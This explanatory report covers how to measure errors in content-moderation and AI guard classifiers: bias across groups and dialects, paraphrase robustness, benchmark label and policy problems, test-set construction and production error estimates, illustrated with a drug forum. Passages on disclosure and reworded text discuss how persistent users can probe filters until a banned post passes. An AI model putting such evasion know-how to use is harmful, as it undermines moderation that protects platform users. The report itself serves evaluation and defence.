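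In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inserted 125 groups into the same hateful phrases and added positive and neutral controls, producing over 1.3 million sentences to test seven systems. Mistral's moderation service gave hate speech about "woke people" an average score of 0.94, while OpenAI's gave it 0.42. Across systems, average scores ranged from 0.82 for sexual orientation to 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Neither gap is necessarily an error, because scores from different models don't share a scale and many policies protect sexual orientation but not activists. Errors are easier to identify in the controls. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. The stricter approach will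 wrongly flag people who use a slur they have reclaimed.

### Misses that persist

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, returned to HateCheck with four recent language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used 421 templates into which HateCheck inserts the same seven groups. For each group, they calculated

excess error = error rate for this group − average error rate for the other six

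on the same templates. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless items passed) above 95%. Yet Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups. On 325 hateful templates, that is about 27 extra misses. The excess was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, and MiniMax missed only two statements about women.

The models' written reasons differed too. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Either reading is defensible because "like you" is ambiguous, but using both is much harder to defend, so the pair reveals an inconsistency even if people disagree about the right label.

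Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess miss rate for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but these changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Operators who add a list of protected groups to a policy should check whether the model misses more hate speech against groups that aren't on the list.

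False alarms seem to differ less between groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but on identical templates the excess was only 3.6 points. Most of its false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The old problem of flagging a sentence merely because it names a group therefore seems to have eased, at least in these models, but hatred of women still gets through more often, as it did with earlier classifiers in 2021. All four models come from Chinese companies, and nobody has repeated the comparison on the commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested.

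### Photographs of women

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers that detect nudity and other content unsuitable for work. All the test photographs were harmless, so every flag was a false alarm. The table shows false-alarm rates on GCC, a collection of images from the web, and MSCOCO, a more carefully collected set of everyday scenes.

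| Classifier | GCC: women / men | MSCOCO: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% / 0.2% | 0.8% / 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% / 0.7% | 5.1% / 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% / 4.1% | 1.2% / 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier flagged nearly one in five photographs of women in GCC, but only one of 11,685 control images without people. It also flagged 8.4% of GCC's photographs of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of those of darker-skinned people, though GCC had eight times as many photographs of lighter-skinned people.

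These photographs aren't pairs, so clothing or pose could explain part of the gap. To look for the cause, Leu and colleagues covered random regions of an image and recorded how the score changed. CLIP-classifier's scores depended mostly on faces, especially women's. In one photograph, its score depended most on a woman's face, although a man beside her showed much more skin. CLIP-distance sometimes reacted to sausages and doughnuts. The audit has no miss rates, partly because the researchers didn't want to download and possess explicit images. Without miss rates, it can't show which of the three classifiers a platform should prefer. OpenAI's card for its CSAM classifier shows the opposite kind of gap, a difference in misses between racial groups.

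### Reworded text

A classifier should give the same verdict when someone rewords a post without changing its meaning. Achara and Chhabra tested this by translating one sentence of each comment into German and back, and by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the whole comment. Back-translation changed the share of flagged comments by at most about 6 percentage points. The rewrites changed it by 20 to 32 points for OpenAI's service and 5 to 13 for Clarifai's, mostly because previously flagged comments now passed.

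Part of that change was correct, because GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to tone comments down, for example by turning "bad man" into "not a good person". When Achara and Chhabra checked 300 harmful comments by hand, 35 had become harmless. Others probably became milder but remained harmful, in which case a lower score is reasonable. However, the measure compares only totals, so it misses flips in opposite directions that cancel out.

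*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used paraphrases meant to preserve the meaning and tested six open guard models. It divided items by the model's original score. Among items that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently called safe, rewording changed 0.25% of verdicts. The figure was 83% among ambiguous items and 50% among those it had confidently called unsafe. Flips near the threshold are to be expected, but confident "unsafe" verdicts should be stable. (The round 50% may rest on only a few items.)

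*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It applied six kinds of English rewording to text for guards that supervise AI agents, and compared the effect with a placebo condition that measured the guards' own noise. Rewording changed verdicts no more than noise did. Recall fell only for gpt-oss-120b with terse wording, by 1.3 points. But polite, wordy phrasing lowered the false-alarm rate by 4.8 points for one guard and raised it by 3.0 for another. The test used newer models and a different task, so it isn't certain that guards for ordinary posts have improved as much.

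This kind of test uses innocent variation. Deliberate evasion is harder to withstand because someone who wants a banned post to pass can keep changing it until a version gets through. Even if a classifier handles 99% of random rewordings correctly, a persistent person may find one it gets wrong.

### Dialects and other languages

The penalty on African American English was one of the first dialect gaps researchers measured. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators labelled a tweet offensive less often when they knew its likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the labels. Scarce training text probably contributes too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the dialect's share of major training datasets at 0.007% to 0.18% of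 documents. *How AI Fails* (2025) found a higher false-alarm rate for African American English at every threshold, so moving the threshold wouldn't have closed the gap. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that adding signs of a speaker's ethnicity to posts flipped some hate speech verdicts in all four language models tested.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) built the largest recent paired test of dialects. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts in five varieties of English, producing 23,080 pairs. NSFW-T, an open text filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, and fewer still in African American English (26.9%) and Jamaican English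 (25.4%).

Kim and colleagues checked whether the filters were reacting to unusual text in general by adding random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of meaning. The filters reacted differently to typos and dialect. Retraining NSFW-T with equal exposure to all six varieties removed the gap. Keeping the unbalanced dataset but drawing equally from each variety during training gave most of the same benefit.

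Machine-written dialect is a weakness of this design. Translating the prompts back showed that they had kept their meaning, but not that dialect speakers would write them that way. Kim and colleagues also count it as over-flagging that another filter, LatentGuard, caught more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English. Those flags were correct, and LatentGuard's error was missing more of the same prompts in standard English.

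Classifiers can also be too strict or too lenient depending on the language. In 2023 Nogara and colleagues reported that Perspective API scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages. *SingGuard* reports that recent guard models often miss unsafe prompts in languages other than English. These models can still have high precision and respectable accuracy, so a developer who checks only those figures won't notice the missed prompts.

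The average gap between English and other languages may now be modest where good models exist. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested the safeguards of AI systems as a whole and found them slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with protection against jailbreaks the weakest. But coverage is very uneven. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found five ready-made hate speech models for English and none for Kenya.

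Good tests in languages other than English are also scarce. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *AprielGuard* (2025) evaluates a guard model on English tests machine-translated into eight languages. The translations pair neatly with the originals, but a translated English sales offer won't contain the slang a dealer in São Paulo would use. The forum would do better to ask members who speak each language to write the test posts.

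### From a failed pair to an error rate

A failed pair proves that a classifier treats two particular inputs inconsistently. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the same logic to software that ranks job applicants. Every finding includes an example in which changing the input changed the outcome, which shows that the edit had an effect. But the audit detects only the influences it tests. A classifier could give the same result whenever "English" is swapped for "Nigerian" and still react to a Nigerian first name.

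Nor does the share of failed pairs give the error rate in real traffic. If six of 25 dialect pairs fail, that is 24%. Suppose 2% of the forum's posts resemble the dialect versions. Then the fault affects roughly

0.24 × 0.02 ≈ 0.5%

of posts, or about five in a week with 1,000 posts. Even this assumes that the 25 pairs are typical, and testers usually write pairs because they expect trouble. A fault that affects few posts may still deserve urgent repair if those posts are calls for help with an overdose.

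### Whether to publish the results

A company has a reasonable argument for keeping such results secret. A failed pair can show a harmful post that passes the filter next to a nearly identical one that doesn't, which helps people evade the filter. Readers can use that information the day it is published, and the company may need months to retrain the classifier.

The usual reply is that anyone with access to a classifier can find its errors without help, which is largely true of public moderation services. Testing 1,000 pairs takes 2,000 calls, which would cost 80 cents at Microsoft's 2024 price of $0.40 per 1,000 calls. Perspective API was free and allowed one request a second, so the same test would take 33 minutes. François and colleagues make a similar case for openness, quoting the American cybersecurity agency CISA's statement that adversaries will often get hold of security tools whether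 or not anyone publishes them.

The reply is weaker for a filter inside a product. A dealer on the drug forum sees no scores, has to wait to see whether a post stays up, and may lose the account after a few attempts. Publishing failed pairs would save that dealer a lot of work. Determined people may find the gaps anyway, but many others wouldn't have looked for them.

Hartmann and colleagues call Perspective API a working counterexample to the fear of disclosure, because Jigsaw disclosed more than its rivals did. Its example shows that a service can operate this openly for years, but not how much evasion the openness caused. None of these audits measured whether its own publication led to more evasion.

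The operator or vendor can avoid most of the conflict between openness and security by publishing the rules, the false-alarm and miss rates for each group, dialect and language, and the number of pairs behind each figure. It shares the exact harmful items that pass only with the team that can fix the classifier and with auditors who agree to protect them. Moderators can use a 30% miss rate for sales offers in Spanish to decide where to look, but the figure gives a dealer little help in disguising a particular offer.

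Harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags are usually safe to publish, and they are what affected users most need to see. Keeping some test items private also prevents a maker from training on them. Users still have to be able to read the rules, because a forum member can't follow a ban on sales, or contest a mistaken removal, without knowing how the forum distinguishes an offer from a warning.

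## What a test set measures

Failed pairs help an operator find a classifier's faults, but measuring its error rates requires a test set, which is a collection of items with known labels. Most published scores come from public test sets, called benchmarks.

To make a benchmark, researchers collect items, adopt a policy that defines "unsafe", and have people or models label each item under it. A tester then runs the classifier, converts its output into the same labels and counts the matches. A different choice at any of these steps can change the score even if the classifier stays the same.

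### Policy mismatch

Suppose two research groups label the same ten posts. One group uses narrow labels, which count only drug sales and requests to buy as unsafe. The other uses broad labels, which also cover advice on taking drugs and accounts of enjoying them. Each group tests the same two classifiers. (1 means unsafe and 0 means safe.)

| Post | Narrow labels | Broad labels | Strict classifier | Lenient classifier |
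|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten pressed pills left, message me" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Swapping two grams of ketamine for cash" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Who can sort me some MDMA for tonight?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Start with a quarter of a pill" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Took two pills on Saturday and loved it" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Wait two hours before taking more" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "He won't wake up, do I give naloxone?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
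| "Blue pills in Leeds tested positive for nitazenes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "My brother died of an overdose last year" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Does anyone know a good dentist?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lenient classifier has the higher F1 under the narrow labels (0.80 against 0.75), but the strict classifier has the higher F1 under the broad labels (0.91 against 0.50). The strict classifier's two false alarms under the narrow labels count as correct flags under the broad ones.

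The same reversal happens on real benchmarks. The Qwen Team ran several guards on prompts from Aegis, which has a strict policy, and from OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, which has a more permissive one. The table shows each guard's F1 scores.

| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI's 2022 set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 |
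| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |

The order is almost exactly reversed. Part of this could come from the share of harmful items in each set, which also affects F1. But switching Qwen3Guard between its two modes alone moves the score by 12 to 15 points.

The Qwen Team found more inconsistency between benchmarks of prompts than between benchmarks of replies. The team suggests that some benchmark makers allow a borderline prompt because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others want to block it. Judging a prompt alone often gives a different result from judging the whole exchange. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), a language model labelled 1,050 exchanges, and its labels matched those of the prompts alone only 62.76% of the time. Most of the mismatches were malicious prompts that had received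 a safe reply.

OpenAI ran into policy mismatch when it built its first moderation model. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the model with Jigsaw's Perspective API in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. OpenAI's model did better in all four comparable categories on OpenAI's test set, while Perspective API did better in four of five categories on a set of comments from Jigsaw. Markov and colleagues found this unsurprising, since each model did best on labels that followed its own taxonomy.

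One remedy is to keep a benchmark's items and replace its labels. For *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google relabelled part of a public set of unsafe images under its own policies, and the number of positive examples fell sharply. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes test prompts that GPT-4o labelled twice, once with Llama Guard 3's policy and once with Aegis's. A developer could have a model relabel items under their own policy, though a person should check the labels.

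### Choosing items and converting outputs

Benchmarks with similar names can contain very different items. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five open benchmarks by meaning. One benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm, and prompt lengths differed. A guard that is weak on privacy would score much worse on the privacy-heavy benchmark than on the self-harm one, even if both used the same policy.

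A classifier's overall score also depends on the mix of sources within a single test set. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports results by source for a filter that looks for malicious instructions hidden in text. Recall varied by more than ten percentage points between sources, and the false-alarm rate varied by a factor of six.

Researchers who combine several datasets also have to convert the labels to a common set. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) merged ten datasets and reduced their categories to "safe" and "unsafe". One dataset sorted tweets about protests into "force" and "peace", and the paper counted all "force" tweets as unsafe. A tweet reporting that tear gas was fired while a crowd called for peace therefore has the label "unsafe". Llama Guard classified it as safe, which is sensible for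 a news report, but the benchmark counts that as a miss.

A classifier's score must also be converted into a label, using a cut-off. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested models on pairs of scenes, one safe and one unsafe. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%, because both scores often fell on the same side of the cut-off. The model would therefore do much better on a test of ranking than on a test of labels.

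A guard's score can also depend on the testing software and the selection of rows. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.756 and 0.671 for the same guard on replies, calculated with the same formula in two testing set-ups that used different rows. On one set of prompts, the two set-ups agreed to within 0.001. Anyone comparing a new guard with published scores should rerun the older guards in the same set-up.

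### Agreement between annotators

Even when people follow the same policy, they don't always choose the same label. For the study of prompts and exchanges, two people and a language model independently labelled the 1,050 exchanges. All three agreed on 948 of them, or 90.3%.

Raw agreement can be flattering. If nearly everything is safe, two annotators who labelled at random but rarely chose "unsafe" would agree most of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

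κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two possible labels, pairs of these annotators agreed on about 93.5% of exchanges on average. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.72, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 77% of exchanges by chance.

Other safety datasets have similar or higher kappa values. Three annotators who labelled replies to jailbreak attacks for *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.79. In Hu's check of the Safety-Flag labels, the two language models reached 0.89 and 0.87. A high kappa shows that the annotators applied the instructions consistently, but those instructions may differ from the developer's policy.

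Markov and colleagues treated low agreement mainly as a fault in the instructions. OpenAI regularly discussed borderline cases and those on which its annotators and internal auditors disagreed, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. Simple agreement was a poor measure of progress because undesired content was so rare. For each category, auditors instead checked ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model scored as likely to be undesired, and calculated F1 from those.

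### Wrong labels

Some labels are mistakes. Machlovi and colleagues list a post about eating yellow snow as a child, which came labeled "unsafe". Llama Guard and OpenAI's service both classified it as safe, which counted as an error.

CourtGuard is a guard in which language models argue for and against a verdict, citing a written policy. Suleymanov and colleagues used it to audit older benchmarks. Three human auditors then reviewed the items it had singled out and changed a label only if they all agreed. They changed 14.67% of the labels in a sample from BeaverTails and 14.44% in a sample from ToxicChat. In another benchmark, JailJudge, a reply that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes was labeled "safe".

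These rates could be too low or too high. The auditors reviewed only the items that CourtGuard selected, so they may have missed other errors. But some of the changes probably reflect a different policy rather than errors, since benchmarks define harm differently, as Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge. Using the corrected labels to compare CourtGuard with other systems would also be unfair, because CourtGuard's output helped determine which labels were corrected.

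Wrong labels limit how well an accurate classifier can score. Let a be a classifier's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

With 14% of labels wrong, a perfect classifier scores 86% and one that is right 95% of the time scores about 82%. A classifier trained on data with the same labelling mistakes could beat both by repeating them. On BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard-8B has an F1 of 86.6 and WildGuard has 84.4, and a gap that small could easily come from labelling mistakes.

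Research on other kinds of benchmark suggests that label errors matter most for the best models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that in difficult image benchmarks, about a third or more of the five most accurate models' errors were on images with wrong or doubtful labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that smaller models tended to overtake larger ones on images whose labels people had corrected, perhaps because the larger models had learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes.

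Developers can find such errors without rereading every item. OpenAI periodically split its training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. Auditors checked a random sample of the items on which the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for suspicious patterns in the answers of many models. Of the items it picked out, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. It also found that makers of new benchmarks often copy labels from older ones, including labels that are wrong.

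### One label or a distribution of judgements

Suppose six of ten annotators call a post hateful and four don't. A single label records only the majority's answer. A classifier then gets full credit for flagging the post and none for not flagging it, even though four of the ten annotators didn't call it hateful.

Some researchers would therefore keep all the judgements. A tester could then compare the classifier's score with the share of annotators who flagged the post, so the ideal score here would be 0.6. This also protects small groups, whose members may recognise an insult that the majority misses. The Measuring Hate Speech dataset, one of the ten that Machlovi and colleagues merged, partly follows this approach. It uses 7,912 annotators' answers to questions about disrespect, violence and dehumanisation to place 39,565 comments on a continuous scale. Machlovi and colleagues split that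 scale in two at 0.5 to fit the dataset into their benchmark.

The main argument against preserving annotator disagreement is that a platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, and the post's author deserves a decision under a rule. An organisation also chooses its own policy, so if a forum allows dosing advice, it doesn't matter that most annotators elsewhere would ban it. Disagreement can also come from vague instructions, in which case preserving it would preserve the confusion. Finally, estimating how annotators are split is expensive because it takes many annotations per item. The hate speech dataset has about 3.4 per comment, which is far too few to tell a comment that 60% of annotators would flag from one that 80% would.

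A single final label is more useful than a distribution of votes for testing a classifier against a developer's own policy, provided the developer also keeps the individual votes. The votes show which of the classifier's errors are on posts that people also found difficult. A distribution makes more sense for a general benchmark of something like offensiveness, where no organisation's rule determines the correct answer.

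### Familiar test items

A benchmark score should predict how a classifier will perform on new content. It can't do this well if the classifier was trained on the same dataset. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, presents a guard from the games company Roblox. The team added all the training prompts from public datasets such as WildGuard to its own training data, then tested the guard on WildGuard's test portion. This practice is common and isn't cheating, but it means the guard had already seen thousands of prompts from the same source as the test.

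Benchmarks also share material. *WildGuard* (2024) notes that SafeRLHF uses the same prompts as BeaverTails, so a guard trained on one has also been trained on the other's prompts.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the best-controlled measurement of this effect. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 samples. In the usual test, cross-validation, Fomin trained the classifier on four fifths of the pooled data and tested it on the remaining fifth, so every dataset could appear in both the training and test data. In the stricter test, Fomin trained the classifier on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out.

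The measure was AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 25 points, depending on the dataset.

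Fomin attributes the gap to the classifiers partly learning to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so knowing the source was often enough to give the right answer. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But this can't fully explain the gap, because there was also one of 12.5 points on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt. Some of the gap may arise because the dataset left out can define "malicious" differently from the rest.

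*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar drop for another simple detector. Leaving ToxicChat out of the data used to set up the detector lowered its AUC on that dataset from 0.846 to 0.706, and leaving out WildGuard lowered its AUC there from 0.864 to 0.718. Neither study retrained the guard models that companies release, which are trained on larger and more varied data and may show a smaller drop.

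*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten released guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and the smallest drop for any guard was 6.5 points. Young suspects that the guards had been trained on the public prompts, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The new prompts were designed to be harder, and 135 of the 145 were harmful, while the public set included hundreds of ordinary, harmless prompts. A guard that passes nearly everything would therefore score reasonably well on the public set and badly on the new one, even if it had memorised nothing.

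*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a small detector got a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts. But the detector was built to catch prompt injection, and the unseen prompts were plain harmful requests, so it may have failed because the task was different.

Exact copies seem to matter less than a shared source. In the test of the prompt-injection filter, 27% of the records were surplus duplicates, but removing them changed every result by less than one point. *StepGuard* (2026) reports a search of the training data of a guard for AI agents for close matches to the test items. Filtering out overlapping material didn't systematically lower the guard's scores. Removing duplicates isn't enough to reassure a developer, because the remaining training items may still share the test's source, style and labelling rules.

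Decision models have a similar problem. *One Offset, Many Models* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) studied general decision benchmarks, not safety benchmarks, and found that for some of them, up to 98% of the items' text also appears in a public training corpus. The paper split each model's improvement over its base model into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that depends on the prompt. Only the prompt-dependent part could come from recognising a test item. For 21 of 27 models, that part was larger on the benchmarks that overlapped with the corpus.

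The drops in these studies vary too much for a developer to reliably correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points.

### Building a test set

The drug forum can avoid most of these problems by testing classifiers on its own posts. The operator should write the policy before anyone labels a post. Otherwise, the moderators may adjust the rules as they go and label later posts under a different policy from earlier ones.

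The next step is to collect perhaps 200 recent posts, half of them sales offers. Only 10% of the forum's posts are offers, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 20. Rarer harms need a more active search. In OpenAI's 2022 data, self-harm appeared in 0.09% of randomly chosen samples. When the company also picked samples that its current model scored as likely or uncertain, the share rose to 1.85%. At those rates, finding 100 examples means labeling about 5,400 samples instead of 111,000.

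OpenAI was collecting training data, and a test set needs more care. If the forum finds its offers only by looking at posts the classifier scored highly, it will leave out the ones the classifier misses, and recall will look too good. It should also use member reports, keyword searches and a random sample. (Precision on a set that is half offers won't match precision on the live forum.)

Two moderators should then label every post independently, without seeing the classifier's verdict. If they disagree on 30 of the 200 posts, the policy probably needs another example or a clearer definition. They should settle the disputed posts but keep them in the set, because removing the hard cases would make every classifier look better than it is.

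The operator has to keep these posts out of the examples in the policy prompt, the training data and the set used to choose a threshold. The same goes for near-copies, such as a dealer's advertisement reposted with a new phone number.

Both error rates should come with an interval that shows how much they could vary by chance. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval. If a share p of n items is wrong and z = 1.96, it runs between

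[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose the classifier misses 20 of the 100 offers and flags 10 of the 100 allowed posts. The table also shows the results for other numbers of posts.

| Result | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 offers missed | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 10 of 100 allowed posts flagged | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| 4 of 20 offers missed (200 random posts) | 20% | 8% to 42% |
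| 80 of 400 offers missed | 20% | 16% to 24% |
| 0 of 100 offers missed | 0% | 0% to 4% |

A test set of 200 posts is therefore enough to reject a bad classifier but not to choose between two good ones whose miss rates differ by three percentage points. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many posts. To compare two classifiers, the operator should run both on the same posts and count the posts that only one classifies correctly, as with paired inputs. The intervals account only for chance in which posts were sampled, not for wrong labels or differences between the test posts and next month's.

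The operator should run the test again whenever the model, the policy or the threshold changes. When the policy changes, the moderators first have to relabel the affected posts. The forum should also replace some of the posts each time, because an operator who keeps adjusting the policy wording until the classifier labels the same 200 posts correctly is fitting the classifier to the test.

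## Measuring errors in production

Half of the forum's test set was sales offers, because the operator needed enough of them to measure the miss rate. Harmful content is usually far rarer in production, so a flag is much less likely to be correct there than in the test set.

Suppose a chat service handles a million messages a day and 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, are harmful. Its classifier misses 10% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

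| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same classifier would flag 900 and 10, for a precision of about 99%. Its error rates are the same in both cases, and only the base rate b differs:

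precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the flags on this service to be right. Confirming a rate that low with the Wilson interval would take about 4,300 harmless test messages without a single false alarm.

### Finding the misses

False alarms are fairly easy to count because they are all among the flagged messages. Reviewing a random sample of 500 flagged messages gives the precision to within about 2.5 percentage points. The 100 misses are scattered among 989,110 passed messages, so a random sample of 5,000 contains half a miss on average, and about 60% of such samples contain none. Finding one miss in the sample instead of none would raise the estimated total from zero to 198.

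One remedy is to sample by score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a policy. Each day it draws a sample using the weight

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and the calculation then corrects for the uneven selection, so an item that was ten times as likely as another to be selected counts a tenth as much.

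The chat service could look for misses in a similar way. Say 80 of its 100 misses are among 9,110 messages that scored just below the threshold, and the other 20 are among 980,000 with low scores. The team reviews 2,500 from each group. The first sample should contain about 22 misses, each standing for 3.6 messages, which gives the correct 80. The second usually contains none, but about one time in twenty it contains one, which stands for 392 messages and raises the total estimate to around 470. The estimate is correct on average, but on a single day it will usually be too low because it leaves out the classifier's most confident mistakes. Using a different model's scores to choose the sample can help.

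Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when harm is rare. If a reviewer catches a share r of harmful items and wrongly marks a share f of harmless ones, then

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks the policy and f, the share of acceptable content wrongly labelled as violating, is also 0.1%, about half of the violations found are false. With the same f, reviewing every message the chat service passed would add 989 false misses to the 100 real ones, making the classifier's miss rate appear to be over 50% instead of 10%. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has relabelled the same items and sent the most influential ones to experts. A small team could have a second person check every apparent miss.

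Another remedy is a second classifier, but it has to check the messages that the first one passed. A cascade doesn't do this. In the production system *SIRF* (2026) describes, for example, the second model rechecks only what a simpler model has flagged.

A second classifier that checks every message may still miss many of the same harmful messages as the first. Suppose each catches 900 of 1,000 harmful messages. If their mistakes were independent, both would catch about 810 of the same messages, and 900 × 900 / 810 gives the true total of 1,000. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of wild animal populations. But if both classifiers catch 880 of the same messages, the formula gives about 920, and the first classifier seems to have missed only about 20 messages when it actually missed 100.

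User reports have a different bias. People rarely report content they were looking for, so a buyer on the drug forum won't report a dealer. At Pinterest, the measured share of violating views correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

Appeals cover false alarms, and many people never appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) argues that the number of successful appeals is still useful as a minimum for the number of wrong removals. If a platform makes a million removals and later reverses 47,000 of them as mistakes, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, regardless of who appealed. If the platform had promised an error rate of 3%, it missed that target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes.

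Confirmed reports similarly set an upper limit on recall. If the same platform removed 140,000 further items only after users reported them, its recall can't exceed 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%. Both limits depend on matching the reversals and reports to the right set of decisions. They can show that a classifier performs badly but not that it performs well, since a company can reduce its successful appeals by granting fewer of them. The paper contains no data, and its three authors work at Meta, which publishes figures of this kind.

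### Silent trial runs

Before replacing a classifier, a company can run the new one alongside the old one on the same live messages and act only on the old one's results. Engineers call this a shadow deployment.

Reviewers can then focus on the messages that only one classifier flags. Suppose both classifiers flag the same 5,000 messages from the chat service, the old one alone flags another 5,890, and the new one alone flags another 400.

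| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old classifier flags | 40 | 5,850 |
| Only the new classifier flags | 70 | 330 |

The new classifier catches 30 more harmful messages and raises 5,520 fewer false alarms. The team learns this by labelling 6,290 messages, without knowing how many harmful ones both classifiers missed.

Running a new classifier silently, without letting it block anything, doesn't show how people will react to it, because users won't reword messages to get past a filter that isn't blocking them. And when the old classifier stops a conversation, the new one can't be tested on what would have followed.

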